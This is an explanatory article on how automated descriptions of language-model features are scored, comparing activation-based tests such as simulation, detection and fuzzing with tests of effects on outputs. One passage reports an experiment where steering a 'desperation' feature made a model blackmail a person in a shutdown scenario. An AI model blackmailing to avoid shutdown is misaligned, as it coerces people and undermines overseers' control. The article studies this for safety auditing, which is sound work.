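# Scoring descriptions of language-model features by their activations and by their effects on outputs

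## What a feature description claims and how it can mislead

Automated interpretability research uses one language model to write short descriptions of another's internal parts, which researchers call features. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical descriptions. People use these descriptions to find out what a model represents, to choose which parts to monitor, and to alter its behaviour by turning a part up or down.

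A model can have millions of features, too many to check by hand, so researchers score the descriptions automatically. One kind of test checks whether the description predicts where the feature is active. Another changes the feature while the model runs and checks whether the description fits what happens to the output. The same description can do well on one and badly on the other, largely because a phrase like "legal clauses" could describe either the text where the feature is active or the feature's effect on the output.

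### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before predicting the next token. A feature is a unit or direction in this internal activity. Its activation is its strength on a given token, which researchers can measure. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) includes a feature that seems to concern idioms. It is active on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and on "socks" in "knock their socks off".

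The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron, one entry in the list of numbers. Neurons are often a poor choice because many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual way around this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train on the model's activity. It approximates the activity on each token, a vector x, as a sum: x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, where dᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i, fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation on the token, and b is a constant. The sum can include many thousands of features. Training penalises approximation errors, and it also penalises large activations, which pushes nearly all of them to zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. Researchers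 don't specify which features the SAE should find. Training also doesn't use the features' effects on the model's output, which Bricken and colleagues considered an advantage because those effects can then serve as an independent check.

Features come out of training without names, and there can be millions of them. Gemma Scope alone has more than 30 million features for two models, though many probably overlap, and its successor covers every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models, according to Google DeepMind.

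### How an explainer writes a description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, record each feature's activation on every token, and collect the passages where the feature activates most strongly. They give these passages to a second language model, the explainer, which writes a short phrase describing what the passages have in common. A scorer, usually another language model or a procedure built around one, then tests the phrase.

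The explainer often has little evidence to work from. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces, for comparison, a pipeline that gives the explainer the five top-activating sentences, each as a list of tokens with their activations. These sentences include no near misses, which are passages on the same subject that leave the feature inactive.

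Descriptions based only on activating text also don't cover what the model does once the feature is active. OpenAI listed this limitation when it announced the original work, which used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Its example was a neuron that activates on full stops, which might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences. The activating text would look the same in both cases.

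### Two claims in one phrase

A reader can take the description "legal clauses" to mean that the feature is active on legal clauses, or that it makes the model more likely to write them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) spells out both readings. On the observational reading, the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept. On the causal reading, the neuron is a mediator of the concept, meaning that the model uses the neuron to process the concept, so changing the neuron should change how the model handles it.

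This builds on an older distinction between information a model encodes and information it uses. A model encodes information if an observer can read it off the model's internal activity, and uses it if the model's output depends on it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested both on multilingual BERT, an older model that represents each word with 768 neurons. They ranked the neurons in three ways by relevance to a grammatical attribute such as tense. To measure encoding, they trained a small classifier to predict the attribute from the top-ranked neurons. To measure use, they changed those neurons and looked at the word the model then predicted. If "sleeps" became "slept", the model used those neurons for tense, and changing them had not changed which verb it predicted.

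The two measurements agreed only in part. Of the three rankings, the one that produced the best classifiers from small sets of neurons was, in most cases, the worst at finding neurons that changed the attribute in the output when altered.

Antverg and Belinkov's results also show how hard it can be to establish that a model does *not* use something. When they set 50 neurons chosen for Spanish gender to zero in an early layer, the model got only 1% of words wrong. When they instead pushed the same neurons towards the values typical of the other gender, it got 49% wrong, and in 37% of cases it produced the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing alone would have suggested that these neurons hardly mattered.

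Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes the concept of war when amplified. These findings are compatible, since English has trade wars and bidding wars, and the feature seems to push the model towards that vocabulary in commercial and social settings. But a description based on only one of them would mislead. If the feature were labelled "competitive business language", someone who amplified it to make a sales pitch livelier would get talk of war. The label "war" would mislead anyone using the feature to flag military content, because it would flag takeover bids and perhaps miss battles entirely.

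A feature's input and output descriptions often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared by hand two descriptions for each of 100 SAE features, one written from activating text and one from the tokens the feature promotes. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, in another 23% the two had to be combined to make sense of the feature, and in 13% they had no clear relation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *From Input to Output*, where 70.7% of 215 features with a well-supported description on each side differed in meaning between input and output. One feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", for unknown reasons.

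The apparent size of the gap depends on how strictly one defines sameness. Liu and colleagues count a feature that goes from trucks to "freight" and "loading" as a change of meaning, though many users would not mind that difference. Both studies looked only at features whose two descriptions had already passed tests, so neither figure is a rate for features in general.

### An invented example: the refund feature

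Real features are messy, so a simple invented example is useful here. Suppose an SAE contains a feature that activates on words about refunds, such as "refund", "money back" and "reimburse". When someone raises its activation, the model apologises. Most of the passages where it is strongest are emails from unhappy customers, because much of the writing about refunds is in such emails. The feature could be described as representing refunds, apologies, or emails from unhappy customers.

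The description "mentions of refunds" matches the inputs that activate the feature, but raising the feature does not make the model bring up refunds. Raising it makes the model apologise, which matches the description "apologies", but the feature stays inactive when somebody apologises for being late to dinner.

An explainer could easily produce the description "customer complaints" from the top passages, but it is wrong about both the feature's activations and its effect on outputs, and the errors are hard to notice. The feature does not activate on a complaint about a rude waiter, but it does activate on a shop's refund policy, where nobody is complaining. The description seems to fit the outputs because complaints and apologies go together, but the model is writing the reply to a complaint, not the complaint itself.

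### Three forms of misleading description

Feldhus and Kopf note that explanations written by language models tend to be more plausible than other kinds, but are not guaranteed to be faithful to what the model they describe is doing. A description is plausible if a reasonable person who saw the evidence would accept it, and misleading if that person would then expect something false of the model. Plausible but misleading descriptions take three main forms.

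A description can be accurate about what activates a feature but mislead readers who take it as a claim about the feature's effect on outputs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show a feature that activates strongly on tokens like "primary", and a label describing those tokens would be accurate. Steering means raising a feature's activation while the model runs, either by adding to it or by fixing it at a high value. When they steered strongly with this feature, the model only repeated the word "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school".

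In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness", which activates on discussions of gender bias. Moving the feature from the bottom to the top of its usable range raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the label might lead a reader to expect less bias. The researchers pointed out that their automatic labels describe the topic of the activating text, not the direction of the feature's influence.

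A description may be right about a feature's effects only under steering, an artificial intervention that can put a model into a condition no ordinary text would produce. Anthropic warned that adding to a feature may create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example from a feature described as "purchasing activities, including buying, viewing, and downloading products". At a moderate setting, the model wrote about buying property. At a stronger one, it wrote "purchase" over and over. The repetition fits the description but is weak evidence of what the feature does at its usual strength. Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept to milder settings for this reason.

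The description "apologies" could mislead in the same way for the refund feature. If the model apologises only when someone sets the feature far above any value it reaches on real emails, the description is correct for that experiment, but a user can't learn from it how the model answers an actual refund request.

A description can be too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that activates on pets and a test set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" is too narrow because it misses the cat, and "animal" is too broad because it also covers the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the neuron. The broad label is harder to catch because every picture that activates the neuron does show an animal, so someone who looks only at those pictures will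 find nothing wrong with it. Explainers seem to err toward broad labels, and Bills and colleagues had already noticed overly broad explanations in the original project.

A description can also be too broad about a feature's effects. "Politeness" would cover the refund feature's apologies, but also much that the feature does not do. A description can even be too broad and too narrow at once. As a description of the refund feature's inputs, "customer complaints" wrongly includes a complaint about a rude waiter and leaves out a refund policy.

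### Why the choice of test matters

When a human expert labels a neuron, a colleague can ask how they chose the label, go back to the texts and dispute it. At the scale of Gemma Scope, nobody does this for more than a handful of features, and people rely on each description's score instead. The scorer is often a language model too, so, as Feldhus and Kopf observe, a high score may partly reflect the scorer's own skill at spotting patterns.

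A score is evidence only about what its test measured. Suppose a feature activates on mentions of refunds and makes the model more likely to apologize. A sound test of activations should pass the description "mentions of refunds" and fail "apologies", and a sound test of effects should do the reverse. "Customer complaints" might narrowly pass either test, depending on which texts the tester picks and how lenient the judge is.

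The test used to score descriptions also affects which ones people see. The research organisation Transluce writes several candidates for each neuron and keeps the one that best predicts activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions selected this way did better than any others on their test of inputs, but did worse on their test of outputs than descriptions written from the tokens a feature promotes.

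A description based only on a feature's activations can miss the effects on outputs that matter most for safety. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a preliminary experiment at Anthropic on several features related to desperation. They used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features made the model blackmail when steered up, even though they had all looked similar on their activating text. An auditor who had only the accurate label "desperation" for each feature would not have known which one to watch.

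## How descriptions are scored by predicting activations

A correlational score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activations. The tester gives the scorer the description and passages for which the activations have already been recorded, but hides the activations. The description scores well if the scorer can use it to work out where the feature is active. The test doesn't change anything inside the model, so a researcher can record the activations once and test any number of descriptions against them.

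The scores differ in whether the scorer has to predict a number for every token, a yes or no for a whole passage, or something looser. The choice matters a lot. One description scored 0.97 on one of these tests and 0.19 on another.

### Simulation

The oldest of the standard scores is simulation, which OpenAI used in its 2023 project on GPT-2. A language model, the simulator, receives the description and a passage and predicts how active the feature is on each token, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true activations. If aₜ is the true activation on token t, pₜ is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages, then:

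r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

A score of 1 means a perfect increasing linear relationship between the predictions and the activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction or adding 3 to all of them leaves r unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale. Chen (2026) notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that OpenAI's released code takes the sums over the tokens of all the test passages together. A description can therefore score higher by identifying the right passages as well as the right tokens within them.

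Most features are rarely active, so a small random sample of passages might not activate the feature at all. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may also have no short description that fits a random sample. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give these as the reasons OpenAI also reported "top-and-random" scores, which are computed on a mix of random passages and those where the neuron is most active.

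Most scores were low. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons with descriptions scoring at least 0.8, or about one in 300. Neurons in one middle layer averaged 0.147 on top-and-random passages. When the researchers searched that layer for directions that were easy to describe, the average rose to 0.718, so the low scores were at least partly due to the neurons rather than the explainer.

Suppose a language model processes the message "Sorry, but please refund this broken kettle and reimburse postage", where each of the ten words counts as one token. The invented refund feature's activation is 8 on "refund", 6 on "reimburse" and zero on the other eight words.

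| Description | Simulator's predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "mentions of refunds" | 8 on "refund" and "reimburse", 0 elsewhere | 0.99 |
| "customer complaints" | 8 on "refund", "broken", "kettle" and "reimburse", 0 elsewhere | 0.60 |
| "apologies" | 8 on "sorry", 0 elsewhere | −0.16 |

The true activations average 1.4, and their squared deviations from that average sum to 80.4. For "mentions of refunds", the predictions average 1.6, their squared deviations sum to 102.4, and the numerator is 89.6. The score is 89.6 / √(80.4 × 102.4), or about 0.99. Predicting 8 instead of 6 on "reimburse" barely lowers the score. "Customer complaints" also leads to high predictions on both refund words, but the false alarms on "broken" and "kettle" lower its score to 67.2 / √(80.4 × 153.6), or about 0.60.

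None of these scores depends on what the feature does to the output. All three would be the same if raising the feature made the model write limericks instead of apologies. "Apologies" ranks last even though it is the only one of the three descriptions that correctly describes the feature's effect.

OpenAI did try a method that involved the output, called ablation scoring. The researchers replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model ran, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. This took a lot of compute, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, the researchers found that plain correlation was a reasonable proxy, so they mostly used that. Ablation scoring would still have given "apologies" a low score, because the simulator still has to predict activations, and the output only determines how much each mistake counts.

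### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that predicting exact activations is mostly wasted effort for SAE features. Such a feature is zero on almost every token, so most of its variation comes from whether it is active at all. In the refund example, a simulator that guessed the same value for both refund words still scored 0.99. The paper therefore proposed treating a description as a classifier, which should separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

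Detection is the most direct way to score a description by predicting activations. The scorer, a language model, receives the description and five short passages in shuffled order. It labels each passage 1 if it predicts that the passage activates the feature and 0 if not. It doesn't have to identify which token activates the feature. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature.

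The usual way to turn the answers into a score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of non-activating passages rejected)

A scorer that accepts 80 of 100 activating passages and rejects 90 of 100 others has a balanced accuracy of 0.85. One that accepts everything gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Balancing matters when the two groups differ in size. With 20 activating passages and 5 others, a scorer that accepts everything is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is still 0.5.

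Paulo and colleagues drew ten activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so that the test covered weak activations as well as strong ones. For one feature, an explainer given only the top passages produced the description "the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things", which scored 0.74 on detection. An explainer given passages from the whole range added colloquial uses such as "buff" and the television character Buffy, and its description scored 0.93. The narrower description would presumably have scored well if the test had used only top passages.

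Fuzzing works on individual tokens. The scorer again receives a description and some passages, but now each passage has markers around some of its tokens, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the description. In activating passages, the markers surround the tokens where the feature is active. In the version on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the other passages are text where the feature is inactive, with the same proportion of tokens marked at random. The score is again balanced accuracy.

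On the kettle message, both tests would penalize the description "customer complaints" less than simulation would. A detection scorer would correctly accept the message because it is a complaint. A fuzzing scorer would see "refund" and "reimburse" marked, and would probably accept them as words from a complaint. The description would lose points only on passages like the refund policy and the rude waiter, so its score depends on how many such passages the test contains.

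An accurate description of a feature's effect can score badly here too. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared descriptions by human experts with those from Delphi, the open-source tool that Paulo and colleagues released. For one feature, the human description was that it anticipates a next token related to applications. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered this the correct causal account, but it scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%.

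### Surprisal and embedding

Paulo and colleagues also proposed two scores in which no model answers questions about the passages.

Surprisal scoring relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to any text. If a passage really is about refunds, a model that has just processed the words "mentions of refunds" should find it less surprising. The test compares the passage's probability after the description with its probability after a fixed filler, "Various unrelated sentences":

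V(passage) = log p(passage | description) − log p(passage | filler)

A good description should give activating passages a higher V than non-activating ones. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a higher V than a randomly chosen non-activating one. Suppose three activating passages have V values of 5, 3 and 1, and two non-activating ones have values of 2 and 0. The activating passage has the higher V in five of the six pairs, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. As before, random guessing gives 0.5.

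Embedding scoring works like a search engine. A small model converts the description and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. The test then measures the cosine similarity between the description's embedding q and each passage's embedding x:

similarity = (q · x) / (|q| |x|)

Activating passages should be more similar to the description than non-activating passages are, and the score is again the AUROC. Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do much better. They noted that both of these scores could probably be improved, so the weak results may be partly because these were first attempts.

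### Generation

All of these tests use passages that somebody has already collected. In a generation test, a language model writes new ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each description to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. They ran all ten through the model under study and took the feature's highest activation in each sentence, on the grounds that a feature may reasonably respond to a single token. The description passes if the average for the first group, m̄(activating), is higher than the average for the second:

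m̄(activating) > m̄(neutral)

Each description either passes or fails, and the paper reports the percentage that passed. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the descriptions written from top-activating text passed, as did 71.2% of those written from a list of the tokens that the neuron most promotes and suppresses, even though the explainer saw no activating text for the latter. Perhaps many neurons respond to roughly the same things they promote. The test is also lenient, since any positive difference is enough to pass.

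For instance, suppose the generator writes five customer complaints and two of them happen to ask for money back. If the refund feature peaks at 8 and 6 on those two and stays at zero on the rest, the average is 2.8. The neutral sentences average zero, so "customer complaints" passes, just as "mentions of refunds" would with an average of 7. An older test, Summarize and Score (SASC), would show the difference. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, it subtracts the average activation on unrelated text from the average on generated text, and divides by the standard deviation of the activations:

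score = (average on generated text − average on unrelated text) / standard deviation

Generated text can include cases that a fixed collection lacks, but the test covers only the cases the generator produces. If all five of its sentences about refunds contain the word "refund", the test doesn't show whether the feature also responds to "money back".

### What each score rewards

Paulo and colleagues examined features on which the scores disagreed. One is active on the word "is" in sentences like "This is needed because Magento…". Its description, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing. Once "is" has markers around it, it's easy to recognize as a linking verb. On detection the same description scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Many English sentences contain a linking verb, so the description barely helps the scorer choose between passages.

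The description of a feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. In the fuzzing test, the markers were either on part of a link or on something that was not a link, so the scorer could easily tell these apart. The simulator had to predict which parts of the address activated the feature, but the description lacked that information.

A description gets a high embedding score mostly when it shares a subject with the activating passages. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on the word "plus", whose description was about logical operators and conjunctions. The description scored 0.73 on simulation, because the simulator could find "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, but 0.43 on embedding, because that sentence has little in common with a remark about grammar. Another description, about words for direction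 and movement, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages mentioned motion, but the simulator picked the wrong words in them.

The same pattern appears across features. Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for 800 descriptions of SAE features from four layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and measured how similarly each pair of scores ranked the descriptions. These are the Spearman correlations, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship:

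| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation, which depend on finding the right tokens, agree fairly well with each other, as do detection, embedding and surprisal, which depend on finding the right passages. Simulation and surprisal hardly agree, so a researcher who kept only the best descriptions by one score would probably throw away many that score well on the other. It's therefore hard to say what a description's "interpretability score" is without naming the test.

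The numbers are also on different scales. In the same paper, the typical description scored 0.76 on fuzzing, 0.74 on detection and 0.29 on simulation. These raw scores exaggerate the gap, because random descriptions scored about 0.51 on fuzzing and detection but about zero on simulation. A fuzzing score of 0.76 is therefore about halfway between the scores of a random description and a perfect one. Scores depend on the scoring model too. When Paulo and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the 8-billion one, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

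### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues tested which score best matched human judgement by having people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 passages. The four options ranged from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". Fuzzing had the highest Spearman correlation with the features' average ratings at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59, surprisal at 0.34 and embedding at 0.32.

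This is decent evidence that the first three scores measure something people also see in the text. It may make fuzzing look slightly better than it is, because the top rating refers specifically to tokens. It is not evidence about effects on the output, because the people, like the scorers, were rating how well a description fit a passage.

There is also some evidence against relying on fuzzing alone. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied details of the procedure in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* and found that fuzzing was the least reliable of four scores and detection the most stable.

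### Why these scores became standard

Cost explains a good deal of their popularity. Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 features with 100 passages each:

| Score | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

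Embedding would cost only about $50. Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to handle every token separately, whereas a detection scorer gives one short answer per passage. The cheaper form of simulation avoids some of this work by reading the probabilities the model assigns to tokens in its own prompt. Companies selling access to the leading closed models did not provide those probabilities, so nobody could actually get the $31,500 price.

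The price gap may be larger than the table shows. Llama and Claude gave similar fuzzing and detection scores, but Claude was better at simulation. Paulo and colleagues therefore thought it was fair to compare simulation on Claude with fuzzing or detection on Llama. At the token-by-token prices, simulation is then more than 300 times as expensive as fuzzing.

At these rates, scoring the 30 million features of Gemma Scope would cost about $200,000 by fuzzing with Llama and about $5.6 million by token-by-token simulation. Prices have changed since, but the ratio between the two costs depends mostly on how many tokens each method needs. Detection and fuzzing are also easy to run on any feature, because they require only a record of its activations and a language model to do the scoring. Paulo and colleagues also proposed a score based on changing the feature, but detection and fuzzing were more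 widely adopted.

### What the public tools use in 2026

Parkhamchuk and Payne call Delphi the current standard for labelling features. The default command in its documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, runs detection. Delphi also offers fuzzing, surprisal, embedding and a modified copy of OpenAI's simulation code. Users can request harder non-activating passages, chosen for their similarity in meaning to the activating ones. For the refund feature, these might include the complaint about the waiter.

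Neuronpedia displays fuzzing scores. According to its page on the score, scoring uses 100 activating passages, ten from each of ten activation levels, and 100 non-activating ones. However, Chen describes stored runs for GPT-2 features that used only 20 activating and 5 non-activating passages, and reports that the site still runs a copy of the code that preceded Delphi. The most recent runs in Chen's sample date from March 2026.

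*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses a form of detection with GPT-4o mini as the scorer. For each feature, the scorer sees ten random passages, the two that activate the feature most strongly, and two from a sample weighted towards strong activations. The score is the accuracy of its predictions. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a scorer that always answered no would be right on ten out of fourteen and score 0.71. The same strategy would score 0.5 under Neuronpedia's formula, so a score of 0.75 is much further above this baseline on Neuronpedia than on *SAEBench*.

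Researchers still use simulation. Transluce used it to select its neuron descriptions, and van der Ben and colleagues included it among their four scores. They define it as a prediction for every token, but in the prompt they published, they ask for one number per text. This might partly explain why their averages on one small model, between 0.57 and 0.71, were so much higher than the 0.29 that Paulo and colleagues reported, though the models and passages also differed.

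Some researchers now combine several scores. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that generates three descriptions for each feature and evaluates each description with three metrics. They used it on 16,384 SAE features, treating agreement as a sign of reliability and sending selected features to a human for inspection.

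## Wrong descriptions that activation scores let through

A description can get a high correlational score even when it is wrong about what activates the feature, which is what the score is supposed to measure. OpenAI's best-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 neurons are the clearest example.

### How accurate the best-scoring descriptions were

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 descriptions picked at random from those that had scored at least 0.8 on simulation. For the observational reading of each description, it tested separately whether the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and whether it is active only on what fits it.

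For the first part, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron was active on them. For the second, they searched a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the description. They also went through the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the rest. This gives three numbers:

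precision = share of strings fitting the description that activate the neuron

recall = share of strings activating the neuron that fit the description

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50 and average F1 0.56. So on average, over a third of the strings that fit a description didn't activate the neuron, and half of the strings that did activate it didn't fit the description. For example, a neuron described as "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on "1959" but not on "2003", and was also active in a sentence about revamping a website. The descriptions still did far better than descriptions paired with neurons at random, which had an F1 of zero.

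The simulation score did not indicate which of the 300 descriptions were accurate, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range. The check also counted any activation above zero, however faint, whereas OpenAI had said only that descriptions with these scores account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Counting faint activations probably explains some of the low recall, but it can't explain the low precision, because it can only raise precision.

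### Why random passages rarely expose a broad label

The same paper shows how a bad description can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test uses ten passages, five where the neuron is most active and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The mistake comes to light only if a random passage mentions "2001". If a share p of all passages do, the chance of that is:

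1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, and none of the top five passages does, the test exposes the mistake about 0.5% of the time. A 95% chance of exposing it would take about 3,000 random passages. If the tester instead writes sentences that fit the description, half of them will contain "2001", and precision will be 0.5.

The same problem raises the score of "customer complaints" as a description of the invented refund feature, because very few random passages are complaints of any kind.

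The formula that turns the answers into a score matters too. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for such formulas. They started with neurons for which they knew the best-fitting concept, along with labels showing which inputs contained it. In the missing-labels test, they deleted half of the labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added wrong labels until there were twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. The score ought to fall both times. The table gives the share of real neurons, in vision and language models, for which it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1:

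| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, on random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, on top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Recall alone | 98.7% | 0% |

Oikarinen and colleagues required more than 90% on both tests, for these neurons and for simulated ones that matched their concept perfectly. Of the 18 formulas they tried, five passed, including correlation, F1 and cosine similarity. Balanced accuracy, the usual formula for detection and fuzzing, failed because a broad description of a rare feature barely changes the score.

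To see why, suppose a feature is active on a share f of passages, and its description covers all of those plus an equal number of others. A perfect scorer accepts every activating passage, and wrongly accepts a share f/(1 − f) of the rest. So:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [1 + 1 − f/(1 − f)] = 1 − f/(2(1 − f))

Suppose a feature is active on 1% of passages, and its description matches all of them plus an equal number of passages where the feature is inactive. The description's balanced accuracy would be 0.995, even though half of its matches are wrong. Its F1 would be 0.67. In a detection test with 100 random non-activating passages, it would cause about one false alarm. Most SAE features are rare, so this weakness affects most of them.

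The table also shows that correlation passes easily on random inputs but fails under top-and-random sampling, where half of the inputs are top-activating ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why OpenAI's high-scoring descriptions have low F1. They also measured how well each formula ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 on random inputs and 0.66 on top-and-random ones.

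*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) prints many descriptions with their fuzzing scores, and some look much too broad. One feature has the description "Initial or partial segments of personal names, specifically surnames" and a score of 0.90. In all five passages printed with it, the surname belongs to an actress: Lena Dunham, Olivia Colman and, three times, Angelina Jolie. The feature may also respond to other people's names, but if it doesn't, fuzzing would have been unlikely to show that, because marks placed at random on other text seldom land on a surname.

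### Near misses and their limits

The obvious fix is to test descriptions on near misses, which are passages that seem to fit the description but don't activate the feature. For the actress feature, these might be passages about male politicians. A tester can generate them from the description or use Delphi's option for harder non-activating passages. There is some evidence that this addresses the right problem. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced their random extra labels with real broader categories, like "animal" for "dog", the results were essentially the same.

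However, generated passages can't show what a description leaves out, so "refunds for broken kettles" would score well as a description of the refund feature. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based on generated text favour narrow descriptions for this reason. The tester also has to search ordinary text for activations that the description doesn't cover, as the researchers did for the 300 neurons.

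Near misses also make scores harder to compare. A description scores lower if the tester chooses closer near misses, and there is no standard for how close they should be.

Scoring a large random sample with F1 or correlation would avoid the need to choose non-activating passages, but it is expensive. If a feature is active on one passage in a thousand, a random sample with 100 activating passages also contains about 100,000 others. At the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection with Llama, scoring that sample would cost about $6 per feature, compared with about half a cent for 100 passages.

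### Test items that give away the answer

Sometimes a scorer doesn't need the description. Chen looked at 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each passage is a window of 17 tokens. In 91.3% of the activating windows, the feature is strongest on the middle token, because the software cuts the window around the peak. Because the marks in an activating window go on the active tokens, the middle token is nearly always marked there, while in the other windows it almost never is.

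Chen therefore tried a rule that outputs yes whenever the middle token has a mark, without using the description or the text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored these runs using the descriptions. A rule that only counts the marks got 0.969, because non-activating windows averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones averaged 1.9.

The middle-token rule's score depends on the positions of the marks, which Neuronpedia didn't store with the scorers' answers. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in non-activating windows were actually at random positions, the rule would get 0.880 and beat the stored scorers on only about half of the runs. The counting rule's result is more secure because it doesn't depend on the positions.

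Other test sets have their own giveaways. In 27 newer Neuronpedia runs on Gemma features, the peak can be anywhere in the window and the middle-token rule is nearly useless (0.552), but counting the marks gets 0.981 against the scorers' 0.794. The current version of Delphi always marks the same position in non-activating passages, and a rule that checks this position gets 0.978. OpenAI's simulation files list the five top passages first. Predicting activity on those five and nothing elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227, whereas GPT-4's published simulations average 0.160 on the same neurons. (Chen thought of this last rule only after seeing the data.)

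There is a limit to how well any rule that looks only at the marks can do:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the marks on activating passages and those on the others. It is the largest difference between the two groups in how common any type of mark pattern is. If the middle token has a mark in 95% of activating passages and 5% of the others, and the groups differ in no other way, then TV is 0.9 and no such rule can score above 0.95. If the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, TV is zero and no such rule does better than chance.

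This suggests fixing the problem by copying the mark patterns of activating passages onto the non-activating ones. Chen derived this fix but didn't build a test set with it. It wouldn't remove cues the scorer can pick up from the text itself, such as a marked word that looks more distinctive than its neighbours.
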